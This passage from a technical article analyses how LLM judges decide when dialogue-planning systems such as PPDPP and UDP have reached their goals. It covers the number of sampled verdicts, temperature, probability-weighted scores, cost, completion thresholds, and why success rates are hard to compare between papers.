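Some conversations need more verdicts than others. If the judge always gives the same answer, $\sigma$ is 0 and one verdict is enough. The worst case under PPDPP's mapping is an even split between "feels worse" and "solved", where $\sigma$ is 1 and averaging ten verdicts still leaves an error of 0.32. Negotiation scores can be noisy even when the judge is mostly consistent, because the only two values are −1 and 1. If the judge finds a deal in nine readings out of ten, $\sigma$ is 0.6, and averaging ten verdicts still leaves an error of 0.19.

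All this concerns the distance between the score and the judge's own expected answer, which may be wrong. Write $\theta$ for the score the conversation deserves, for instance the one a careful human reader would give. The average squared error is then

$$E\big[(v-\theta)^2\big] = (\mu-\theta)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{l}$$

The first term, the squared bias, does not depend on $l$. Suppose the careful reader thinks that the patient in the example feels better but no more than that, so $\theta$ is 0.5 and the bias is 0.2. With one verdict the squared error is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, and its square root, a typical error, is 0.32. Ten verdicts reduce the typical error to 0.21, and ninety more reduce it only to 0.20.

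The formula requires the verdicts to be independent draws, which separate calls with the same prompt normally are. It doesn't require the judge's mistakes to be independent, and they aren't, since a polite phrase that misleads the judge once will tend to mislead it in all ten readings. Averaging more verdicts doesn't remove these shared errors, as both *CyclicJudge* (2026) and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) point out.

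*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gives some idea of how random variation between calls compares with bias. It ran one judge, GPT-4o Mini, ten times on 200 outputs per task, and had three judges from different companies score another 200 outputs for each measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated calls to the same judge varied with a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on what it was rating, while the three judges differed from one another by 0.100 to 0.221. Averaging ten calls would cut 0.054 to 0.017 but leave the disagreement between judges as it was. When judges' averages settle on different scores, at least some of the judges must be biased. These results overstate the contrast for PPDPP, which samples its judge at temperature 1.1, because GPT-4o Mini ran at temperature 0, where repeated calls vary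 much less.

### PPDPP with one verdict and with ten

Deng and colleagues compared sample counts of $l$ = 10 and $l$ = 1 in two experiments. In the first, they used F1 to measure how well the judge's labels for the conversation matched human labels. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100. In the second, they trained policies and measured how they performed.

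| | Negotiation | Emotional support | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 against human labels, $l$ = 1 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 90.3 |
| F1 against human labels, $l$ = 10 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 94.6 |
| Success rate, $l$ = 1 | 59.57% | 83.07% | 79.65% |
| Success rate, $l$ = 10 | 61.17% | 84.62% | 84.07% |
| Average turns, $l$ = 1 | 5.87 | 4.67 | 3.29 |
| Average turns, $l$ = 10 | 5.62 | 4.56 | 3.03 |
| Sale-to-list ratio, $l$ = 1 | 0.2623 | – | – |
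| Sale-to-list ratio, $l$ = 10 | 0.3376 | – | – |

Using ten verdicts instead of one improves the F1 score on every task, by 2.3, 5.2 and 4.3 points. Deng and colleagues drew 50 conversations per task for their main check of the judge, and if they reused those here, the gains amount to about one to three conversations per task. The single verdict is also a weak baseline because it was sampled at a temperature of 1.1. Anyone using only one verdict would set the temperature to 0 and take the judge's most probable answer. Part of the gain from ten verdicts therefore came from reducing noise that the temperature setting had introduced.

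The training experiment is easy to misread as a comparison of two complete systems. In both versions a judge with ten verdicts decided when a conversation was finished, and only the reward changed, coming from either ten verdicts or one. The experiment therefore gives no information about how a policy would turn out if a single verdict also ended the conversations. (The sample count affects those decisions too, most sharply where the rule demands unanimous verdicts.)

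The gains in success rate amount to only a few conversations: 115 successes instead of 112 in 188 negotiations, 110 instead of 108 in 130 support conversations, and 95 instead of 90 in 113 lessons. If the test cases were a random draw, chance would move these counts by about 7, 4 and 4. Both versions were tested on the same cases, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than it would be with separate random draws. But Deng and colleagues report a single result for each version, and another training run might well have reversed the smaller differences.

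Before any reinforcement learning, the policy that only imitated human conversations succeeded in 95 of the 130 emotional support cases, so training on single verdicts accounts for 13 of the 15 successes that PPDPP eventually gained. This is plausible because training also averages: over 1,000 practice conversations, chance errors in the reward offset each other. In tutoring, however, the imitating policy succeeded in 90 of 113 lessons, exactly as many as the policy trained on single verdicts, so the whole gain appeared only with averaging. It is hard to see why noise would matter so much there. A lesson counts as complete only when all ten verdicts are "fully correct", and a single extra verdict on such a clear transcript would nearly always agree, so the single and averaged rewards can differ much only in lessons that fail.

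The larger change is in the price that the buyer negotiates. The sale-to-list ratio rose from 0.2623 to 0.3376. Deng and colleagues attribute the benefit of sampling to a finer reward, since a single verdict can take only one of a few fixed values and an average can fall between them. But if the single-verdict reward in negotiation took only the values for "deal" and "no deal", the buyer had no incentive to bargain, and the ratio was lower because the reward left out the price. If the reward did include the price, it was already continuous, and averaging could have helped only by smoothing out misread prices. The description fits the first reading better, in which case the table's most impressive result has little to do with the number of samples.

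### Averages against the most probable answer

PPDPP's experiment doesn't compare an average with the judge's single most probable answer. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) made this comparison in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to rate responses to open-ended tasks from 1 to 5. For each response, they collected one score by greedy decoding (equivalent to temperature 0) and five by random sampling. They combined the five by majority vote, median and mean, and checked how well each result correlated with human scores.

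| Judge | Greedy | Majority | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

The mean also came first in the ten other combinations of judge and prompt that Yamauchi and colleagues tried. They suggest that this is because the mean can be 4.5 when a judge's verdicts are split between 4 and 5, while a vote or a median has to be one or the other. The GPT-4o results support this explanation. A majority vote also cancels random noise, but it gained only 0.012 over greedy decoding, against 0.031 for the mean. More than half of the benefit therefore came from keeping the intermediate values, which can be used in a reward.

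These gains are smaller than the gain from a well-written prompt. When the researchers removed the scoring criteria from the prompt, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.666 to 0.591, more than twice as much as averaging had added. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score made almost no difference when the prompt included criteria and a model answer (0.666 with reasoning, 0.664 without), but it raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487 when the prompt included neither. PPDPP's judge gives its verdict without reasoning first.

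*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports much larger gains with newer models. The test contains 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three worse ones. The judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and it gets the question right only if the good response scores higher than all the others. With one score per response, GPT-5.4 was right 71.7% of the time at temperature 1. With the mean of eight scores, it was right 81.5% of the time, at five times the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved similarly, from 72.3% to 82.7%. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of the gain. Smaller models benefited more. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini rose by 14.4 points to 79.2%, at 1.2 times the cost of a single score from the full model.

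Part of this improvement comes from breaking ties. Whole-number scores often coincide, and Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of questions with one score and on 4.5% with eight. Breaking ties at random could have raised the single-score judge's accuracy by up to 10 points and the eight-score judge's by about 2, which would remove most of the difference between them. A dialogue judge doesn't choose among four candidates, so this benefit won't carry over in full, although fewer identical rewards may help distinguish good conversations from slightly better ones during training.

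Lail and Markham also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and they note that reasoning reduces the variation between calls and might replace some of the sampling. Their texts averaged about 576 tokens, and results may differ for a long tutoring session.

### What the temperature setting changes

A higher temperature spreads the verdicts out. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, measured this spread by having a judge score each of 30 responses five times at three temperatures. The judge rated sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme flattery). Ten responses were written to contradict the user, ten were neutral and ten were written to flatter.

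| Temperature | Mean standard deviation per response | Median | Rank correlation with the intended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.884 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.893 |
| 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.881 |

Individual scores became about fifteen times more variable between temperature 0 and 1, but the order of the averaged scores hardly changed. This suggests that a designer can raise the temperature to get graded scores without changing the ranking much. The test was easy, though, because the three groups were extremes by design, and even a fairly erratic judge could tell contempt from flattery. Neighbouring turns of a counselling session differ far less. The gap between the mean and the median shows that most responses produced little disagreement and a few produced a lot.

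*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports the same unevenness for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which compared pairs of responses to 29 tasks, 50 times each. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% and 13.9% of verdicts, respectively, went against the judge's own majority. The median task had a flip rate of only 4% or 6%, depending on the judge, but each judge had eight tasks with rates above 20%. At temperature 0, with ten repetitions, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

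Yagubyan then calculated how many verdicts a majority vote needs to agree with the majority of all 50. One verdict agreed 86.6% of the time, three were enough for 90%, and eleven were enough for 95%. For the 15 harder tasks, reaching 90% took fifteen verdicts, and even 50 were too few for a reliable 95%. PPDPP's ten verdicts would therefore be ample for a typical conversation, though not for a disputed one. But Yagubyan chose pairs of nearly equal quality as a stress test, and agreement with the 50-verdict majority measures whether a judge is consistent, not whether it is correct.

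The protocol also shuffled the order of the two responses between trials. GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever came first, so order probably caused some of the flips. If the repetitions at temperature 0 used the same shuffling, the 2.8% and 7.9% overstate how much verdicts vary on an identical prompt.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Scores still vary somewhat when the prompt is identical. Dalerci and colleagues set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed (the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices), but GPT-4o Mini still returned different scores on different runs.

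Identical calls can give different results because of rounding. A language model computes its probabilities by adding long lists of numbers, and the computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The same additions in the same order give the same result, so rounding makes identical calls differ only when the order changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order changes by citing an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and they may change the order of the additions to suit the size of the batch. A judge's request might share a batch with three others now and with sixty others a minute later.

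The resulting differences are tiny, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the chosen word only when the top two candidates have almost equal scores. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same mechanism and says the differences can accumulate from word to word in a longer answer. A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict therefore has many more chances to diverge than one that picks a sentence from a list. This may be why Lail and Markham, whose prompt asked for a short explanation first, still gained 4.6 points from eight scores at temperature 0.

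This variation can't replace sampling because it doesn't reproduce the judge's probabilities. In the example conversation, where "feels better" has a 60% chance, almost every call would return "feels better" and the score would be 0.5 instead of 0.7. The score would also jump from 0.5 to 1.0 if a reply moved the chance of "solved" from 49% to 51%, while changes below 49% wouldn't affect it.

### Reading the probabilities directly

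Sampling is a roundabout way to learn probabilities that the model has already computed. Kwon and colleagues had suggested using those probabilities as a graded reward, and a designer can do so with a single call. If $q_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to option $k$, and $m_k$ is the value of that option in the mapping, the score is

$$v = \frac{\sum_k q_k\, m_k}{\sum_k q_k}$$

For the example conversation, this gives 0.7 with no sampling error, as if $l$ were infinite. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the yes-or-no version of the formula and treats a sampled verdict as the same information reduced to one bit.

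PPDPP's options are whole sentences, which makes their probabilities slightly awkward to read. Only "solved" begins with "Yes", so its probability is available at the first word. The other three begin with "No", so the program has to follow the branches. The next word is "but" for "feels better", while "worse" and "the same" separate three words later. Having the judge answer with a single letter would avoid this.

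Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the probability-weighted mean with the most probable score, using GPT-4o and three small models as judges. The mean matched people's preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored responses one at a time and without explanations, the mean raised accuracy on the RewardBench dataset from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ties explain less of the gain here than in Lail and Markham's test, because a tie earned half a point. When GPT-4o's most probable scores tied, the right response had the higher mean 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat the single most probable one.

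The method needs a provider that returns probabilities, and not all do. *Auditing the Judge* mentions a commercial service that returns only the twenty most probable tokens. Four options will usually fit within the twenty, but the program must add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", and it will miss any variants outside the twenty.

The formula can also hide the judge's failure to choose a permitted option. It divides by the total probability of the permitted options, so if the judge was 70% likely to write something else, the remaining 30% still produces a normal-looking score. Ten sampled replies would have exposed the problem, because most would match no option. Recording the denominator along with the score would expose it too.

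Probabilities are most misleading when the judge reasons before it answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an explanation reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the model has written three sentences in favour of "solved", it will assign nearly all the probability to "solved", even if it could just as easily have written an explanation for the other verdict. Suppose that 40% of the judge's possible explanations favour "solved", which scores 1.0, and the rest favour "feels better", which scores 0.5. The average score is then about 0.7, but the probabilities after any one explanation give a score near 1.0 or near 0.5, which is about as noisy as a single verdict. Estimating the average therefore requires several explanations.

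This may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about reasoning. Wang and colleagues read the probabilities after one explanation and found that reasoning often made judges worse. The mean did better without explanations in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. Yamauchi and colleagues averaged scores from five explanations, which would have restored the spread, and found reasoning harmless or helpful.

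### What ten verdicts cost

At ten verdicts per turn, the 1,000 conversations of a PPDPP training run could require up to 80,000 verdicts. The real number is lower because successful conversations end early. The emotional support policy averaged 5.24 turns before reinforcement learning and 4.56 after, which suggests about 50,000 verdicts. If each verdict is a separate request, the judge makes ten requests per turn and the two role-players make one each.

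The bill depends heavily on how the program asks. Some providers accept one request for several answers and charge for the prompt once. For $T$ judged turns, with $a$ tokens in the prompt, $b$ tokens in a verdict and prices $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ per token, the costs are

$$C_{together} = T\,(a\,c_{in} + l\,b\,c_{out}), \qquad C_{separate} = T\,l\,(a\,c_{in} + b\,c_{out})$$

The table below shows the cost for the maximum of 8,000 turns, assuming that the judge's prompt and transcript average 400 tokens and a verdict takes 10. The prices are from Lail and Markham: $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, and $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini.

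| Judge's work per turn | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | $9.20 | $2.76 |
| Ten verdicts, one request | $20.00 | $6.00 |
| Ten verdicts, ten requests | $92.00 | $27.60 |
| Ten verdicts with 200 tokens of reasoning each, one request | $260.00 | $78.00 |

Ten short verdicts in one request cost little more than twice as much as one, because the transcript makes up most of the bill. Asking for reasoning with each verdict adds more to the cost, because the provider charges for every explanation. A single training run is still cheap at these prices, but the cost matters more to a team that repeats the run for several tasks, prompts and random seeds, or that wants long explanations from an expensive model.

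### Stopping before the tenth verdict

On most turns, fewer than ten verdicts are enough to determine whether the conversation is finished. In PPDPP's negotiation and tutoring tasks, completion requires an average score of 1.0, so a single verdict below the top option rules it out and the program can stop sampling. If each verdict has a 50% chance of rating a translation fully correct, the program needs about two verdicts on average; at 90%, it needs about 6.5. With a lower threshold, the program can stop once the remaining verdicts could no longer change the outcome.

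This shortcut leaves PPDPP's training unchanged on all but the last turn, because the policy receives a fixed penalty while a conversation continues, whatever the exact score. When the eighth turn ends in failure, the score becomes the reward, so the program should collect all ten verdicts. An average cut off at the first bad verdict would be too low, because sampling stops early only after a bad verdict. Early stopping also requires separate requests, so it can cost more than requesting ten verdicts at once. With the prices and lengths assumed above, ten verdicts requested together cost about as much as 2.2 requested separately.

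A looser rule, such as stopping after three identical verdicts, is riskier. If the judge answers "solved" 80% of the time and "feels better" otherwise, the expected score is 0.9. But the first three verdicts are all "solved" 51% of the time, in which case the program records 1.0.

For a batch of finished transcripts, such as a test set, the program can sample more verdicts for some transcripts than for others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, begin with a few scores for every item to estimate how much each one varies. They then give each further call to the item with the largest $\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of scores it already has, using a cautious upper estimate of $\sigma^2$. Suppose two conversations have variances of 0.06 and 0.01 and there are twenty verdicts to share. An equal split leaves errors of 0.077 and 0.032. Giving seventeen to the first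 and three to the second lowers the larger error, leaving both at about 0.06. In their experiments, this method reached the same worst-case error with almost half the calls of the nearest practical alternatives. The method suits training less well, because the turns of a conversation arrive one at a time and the program must judge each one before the next can begin.

Others set a target precision and stop sampling when they reach it. At the UK AI Security Institute, Pilditch developed such a rule for tests that normally repeat every item a fixed number of times (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026). In an evaluation of 200 items with ten repetitions each, the rule cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials across nine settings, and the overall conclusions were equivalent. The stopping rule in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) needed up to 46.3% fewer samples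 than one based on variance.

These savings come from cutting repetitions where the answer is already clear. Using disagreement to decide when to call a stronger judge has worked less well. Lail and Markham gave extra GPT-5.4 calls to responses on which the mini model's scores varied, and reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the cost of their baseline. Eight scores from the mini model alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost. The variation predicted errors poorly. Given one wrong and one right judgement, it was higher for the wrong one only about 60% of the time.

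## Setting the threshold for completion

The program turns a score into a decision by comparing it with the threshold $\epsilon$. If $n_k$ of the $l$ verdicts fall on option $k$, and the mapping gives that option the value $m_k$, the conversation ends when

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_k n_k\,m_k \ge \epsilon$$

The mapping, the sample count and the threshold together determine which conversations count as complete. In emotional support, for example, if the threshold is 0.6 and all ten verdicts are either "solved" or "feels better", a conversation needs at least two "solved" verdicts to count as complete with PPDPP's mapping and at least six with UDP's.

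### When every verdict must agree

For negotiation and tutoring, Deng and colleagues set the threshold at 1.0, so all ten verdicts must be "deal" or "fully correct". Suppose a buyer and seller have agreed on a price and the judge answers "deal" in 95% of its readings. The chance that all ten verdicts are "deal" is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. If the judge is right in 90% of its readings, the chance is 35%.

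| Verdicts sampled | Judge answers "deal" 95% of the time | 90% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | under 0.001% |

Under a unanimity rule, sampling more verdicts makes completion harder to reach, so raising $l$ to smooth the reward also changes the definition of success. The benefit, shown in the last column, is that ten verdicts almost never end the conversation if the judge wrongly reports a deal half the time. The rule gives much less protection against a consistent misreading. A judge that wrongly reports a deal 95% of the time will still end the conversation in 60% of cases.

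Allowing one or two dissenting verdicts removes most of the missed completions. If nine out of ten verdicts are enough, a judge that is right 95% of the time detects 91% of completions, and if eight are enough, 99%. For the judge that wrongly answers "deal" half the time, the chance of a false completion rises to 1% with nine and 5% with eight. The designer also has to consider how verdicts map to scores when setting the threshold. In negotiation, one "no deal" among ten verdicts lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 has the same effect as 1.0. In tutoring, one "partly correct" lowers the score only to 0.95, while one "incorrect" lowers it to 0.8, so a threshold of 0.95 would allow a single "partly correct" but no "incorrect".

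*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu et al.) also rejects a deal if any verdict is "no deal", but it samples three verdicts, so the judge that is right 95% of the time passes 86% of real deals instead of 60%. The price must also be no higher than the seller's listed price, so a buyer who pays the full asking price counts as a success.

### Whether "feels better" is enough

PPDPP's threshold for emotional support is 0.5, the same as the value of "feels better". Deng and colleagues give two different rules for completion. In the main text, the goal is complete when the score is "not less than" the threshold, but in the appendix the score must be greater than the threshold. Ten verdicts of "feels better" give a score of 0.5, which ends the conversation under the first rule but not under the second.

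They probably used the first rule. No score can exceed 1.0, so under the second rule no negotiation or lesson could have succeeded. They may still have used the second rule for emotional support, because a program can use a different comparison for each task.

With PPDPP's values, the first rule reduces to

$$n_{solved} \ge 2\,n_{same} + 3\,n_{worse}$$

"Feels better" verdicts count neither for nor against completion, because their number cancels out. It takes two "solved" verdicts to offset each "feels the same", and three to offset each "feels worse". The conversation with the patient in the job crisis ended when they were "ready to work on finding ways to cope", possibly without a single "solved" verdict. The second rule is hardly stricter, since one "solved" and nine "feels better" verdicts give a score of 0.55, which ends the conversation.

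*Simulating Before Planning* sets a much higher bar for UDP. "Better" is worth 0.1, and the score must exceed 0.6. The same algebra gives

$$4\,n_{solved} > 5\,n_{better} + 11\,n_{same} + 16\,n_{worse}$$

where $n_{solved}$ includes verdicts of "accepted", which have the same value. Here "better" counts against ending the conversation.

UDP took this threshold from LDPP, a planner that learns its moves from recorded conversations instead of choosing from a fixed list. He, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced LDPP in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*. They explain that, with a threshold of 0.6, the judge must return the verdict that the goal has been achieved at least six times out of ten. Six isn't always enough, because six "solved", three "better" and one "same" average 0.58. They also give PPDPP's threshold as 0.1, but PPDPP's own paper gives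 it as 0.5. They may have been translating PPDPP's rule into their own scale, since 0.1 is the value of "better" in LDPP's mapping.

The table below shows how often each rule, applied to ten verdicts, would end a conversation when the judge answers "solved" with a given probability and "feels better" otherwise.

| Chance of "solved" per verdict | PPDPP, score at least 0.5 | PPDPP, score above 0.5 | UDP, score above 0.6 |
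|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 65% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 100% | 99% | 17% |
| 60% | 100% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 80% | 100% | over 99.9% | 97% |

When the threshold lies inside the range of scores, taking more verdicts makes the conversation more likely to end if the judge scores it above the threshold on average, and less likely if the judge scores it below. More verdicts make a unanimity rule stricter in every case. For persuasion, Liu and colleagues use UDP's values and a threshold of 0.6, but with three verdicts. Two verdicts of "agree" and one of "positive" average 0.7 and pass, while two of "agree" and one of "neutral" average 0.5 and fail. If the judge answers "agree" 40% of the time and "positive" otherwise, three verdicts end the conversation in 35% of cases and ten in 17%. If it answers "agree" 80% of the time, the figures are 90% and 97%.

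### A check after every turn

These figures are for a single check, but the program checks after every turn. If each check on an unfinished conversation has a 5% chance of a false completion, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in eight turns is

$$1 - 0.95^8 = 0.34$$

If each check has a 5% error rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error over ten turns, the limit in UDP and LDPP, is 40%. To keep that chance at 5% over eight turns, each check could have an error rate of only 0.64%.

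Repeated checks, however, make missed completions less likely. If a check recognises a finished conversation 60% of the time, two checks catch it in 84% of cases and three in 94%, provided that turns remain and the person doesn't relapse. The error rate on a single check therefore overstates the harm from a strict rule and understates the harm from a lenient one.

In practice, the checks are correlated, because at each turn the same judge, with the same biases, answers the same question about a transcript that has grown by only one exchange. A polite phrase that misleads it at turn three is still in the transcript at turn four and can mislead it again. Suppose the 5% is an average over two kinds of conversation. In 90% of conversations, the judge never makes a false completion, and in the other 10%, something in the transcript gives every check a 50% chance of one. Over eight turns, almost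 all conversations of the second kind end too early, so the overall rate is about 10%, compared with 34% if the checks were independent.

Correlation between the judge's errors makes the total error smaller but harder to remove, because the errors are concentrated in conversations that the judge misreads. A policy that tends to produce such conversations would encounter errors far more often than the average error rate.

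The random part of the score changes between checks because the program draws new verdicts each time. If a patient's state doesn't change for eight turns, and the judge returns "solved" 40% of the time and "better" otherwise, each check under UDP's rule has a 17% chance of ending the conversation. Over eight checks the chance is 77%, even though the judge's expected score of 0.46 is well below the threshold. Drawing forty verdicts per check would reduce these chances to 2% and 14%.

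### Requiring the result to last

A designer can guard against a single pass that occurs by chance by ending the conversation only after two consecutive passes. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% error rate, this lowers the chance of a false completion over eight turns from 34% to under 2%. In the example with two kinds of conversation, it lowers the chance only from 10% to 8%, because a judge that wrongly passes a transcript at one turn will often do so again at the next.

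The second pass should come after another exchange, which gives the person a chance to qualify what they said. A patient who responds "thank you, that helps" may say one turn later that nothing has really changed. Judging the same transcript again would only add verdicts. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) applies a stricter version of this idea, counting persuasion as successful only if the promise to donate still holds when the dialogue ends. It also reports how many dialogues contained any promise, so readers can see how many people changed their minds.

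Requiring two consecutive passes works badly with a unanimity rule. If each check recognises a finished conversation 60% of the time, the first pass takes 1.7 checks on average, but two in a row take 4.4, more than half of PPDPP's eight turns. If the rule instead accepts eight verdicts out of ten, and the judge is right 95% of the time, two in a row take just over two checks on average. The program also needs a rule for goals reached on the last turn, when no second check is possible, and could allow one extra exchange for confirmation.

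Whether the extra turn is worthwhile depends on the task. The judge can see from the transcript whether the parties made a deal or a translation is correct, so further talk adds little. An extra turn is more useful in emotional support, where the designer cares a lot about whether the improvement lasts.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled conversations

None of the papers on these systems measures the errors its threshold causes. A designer can measure them using a few hundred conversations in which people have marked the turn, if any, where the dialogue reached its goal.

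The conversations should run to the turn limit even if the judge would have stopped them. Otherwise there is no way to tell what a higher threshold would have done. For example, in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu and colleagues report that the Qwen3-0.6B version of the planner succeeded in all 195 test conversations with the harder simulated patient, after 1.65 turns on average. The judge rated 194 of those successes "somewhat better" and one "resolved". Because the program stopped the 194 conversations at "somewhat better", we can't tell how many of those patients could have reached "resolved".

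The designer has to settle the sample count, the mapping and the wording of the question before the threshold, because each changes what the threshold does. The program then scores every turn and tries each possible threshold on the stored scores. Ten verdicts allow only a few dozen different averages in emotional support and 11 in negotiation, so there are few thresholds to try. For each one, the designer counts the conversations that would have ended before the goal was reached (false completions) and those that reached it but would never have passed (missed completions), and plots both counts. Counting whole conversations instead of single checks is important because the counts then include the effect of repeated checks, however correlated those checks are.

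Raising the threshold trades one error for the other, so the choice depends on their costs. If a false completion costs $c_F$ and a missed completion costs $c_M$, the best threshold minimises

$$C(\epsilon) = c_F\,F(\epsilon) + c_M\,M(\epsilon)$$

where $F$ and $M$ are the two counts. The numbers below are invented, for 200 labelled conversations.

| Threshold | False completions | Missed completions | Cost if both errors count 1 | Cost if a false completion counts 3 |
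|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 | 2 | 32 | 92 |
| 0.65 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 35 | 37 | 41 |

The best threshold is 0.65 when both errors are weighted equally, and 0.80 with the heavier penalty on false completions. In training, a false completion is usually the worse error because it rewards the policy for an unfinished job, while a missed completion mostly wastes turns. A missed completion can matter more in tasks where continuing does harm, such as persuasion, where the agent would keep pressing someone who has already agreed.

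The sample should also resemble the conversations the system will produce. False completions are more common when few conversations reach the goal, so a threshold chosen on transcripts from skilled human therapists may be too lenient for an untrained policy.

It helps to place the threshold between two attainable scores, so that the result is the same whether the program checks for a score above the threshold or at least equal to it. PPDPP's averages for emotional support move in steps of 0.05, and ten verdicts of "feels better" average 0.5. A threshold of 0.525 would exclude that score, and one of 0.475 would include it.

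The chosen threshold will look better than it really is on the conversations used to choose it, because some of its advantage is luck. The designer should therefore measure its errors again on whole conversations that played no part in the choice. Holding out individual turns isn't enough, because two turns of the same conversation share most of their text.

Changing the judge model means setting the threshold again. He et al. evaluated their systems with two versions of the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and kept the threshold at 0.6. The success rate on 200 emotional support cases fell from 62.3% to 25.0% for LDPP without its final training stage, but only from 90.3% to 86.0% for the full system. The weaker system's conversations probably ended with scores close to the threshold, where a small change in the judge reverses many decisions. Current systems use judges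 that differ much more from the original. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), GPT-5 chooses among four levels, and the average of ten verdicts must exceed a preset threshold. A threshold that worked for a 2023 model could be too strict or too lenient for GPT-5.

### Comparing success rates between papers

Success rates in papers on dialogue planning don't all measure the same thing, though papers often list rates from earlier work beside their own in one table. Even for emotional support alone, the rules for deciding whether a dialogue has reached its goal differ in almost every part.

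| System | Value of "better" | Verdicts | Score needed | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPDPP | 0.5 | 10 | at least 0.5 (main text) | 8 |
| LDPP | 0.1 | 10 | above 0.6 | 10 |
| UDP | 0.1 | 10 | above 0.6 | 10 |
| Planner in *Stop Training Against Soft Users* | 0.5 | 3 | at least 0.5 | 8 |

*Simulating Before Planning* tested PPDPP and the newer UDP under one rule, with the same simulated patients, and found success rates of 70.9% for PPDPP and 83.2% for UDP. *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a planner that searches for the best sequence of moves and adapts it to a description of the user, also lists both systems in its table for emotional support. PPDPP appears slightly better there, at 84.6% to UDP's 83.2%, but each figure comes from the system's own paper.

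The persuasion table has a similar problem. It shows 46.3% for PPDPP and 79.5% for LDPP. PPDPP's figure comes from UDP's tests, in which the researchers gave the simulated users varied and sometimes unwilling characters, while LDPP's comes from its own tests. PPDPP reached 74.5% in LDPP's tests, so the gap there was 5 points rather than 33. Liu and colleagues reproduce the table's two figures in their comparison, where their planner leads with 85.9%. Rakib and colleagues likewise set DialogXpert's results beside PPDPP's published ones.

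The completion rule can't explain all of these differences. The simulated users, the model that writes the agent's sentences and the turn limit also changed, and the published numbers aren't enough to separate their effects. But the definition of success can matter a lot even when everything else stays the same. Liu and colleagues also report a stricter success rate, which counts a success only if another judge finds the simulated user's replies rational up to that point. Their full planner and a version without its opening routine had similar ordinary success rates in persuasion, 85.9% and 82.8%. Under the stricter definition, the rates were 55.6% and 28.3%.

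The stricter rate counts a success only if its replies average at least 0.7, where each reply scores 1 if rational, −1 if irrational and 0 if the judge's answer is unreadable. One irrational reply in six gives an average of (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67, so it disqualifies any success that took six turns or fewer. These conversations lasted about four turns on average, so the threshold mostly works as another unanimity rule.

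A fair comparison requires rerunning every system with the same judge, completion rule, simulated users and turn limit. Where that is impractical, comparisons within one paper are still informative, but its percentages shouldn't be compared with those in another paper.

### The soft success rate

He and colleagues noticed that success rates varied a lot between runs and added a second measure, the soft success rate. It is the average of the final scores over all $N$ test conversations:

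$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j^{final}$$

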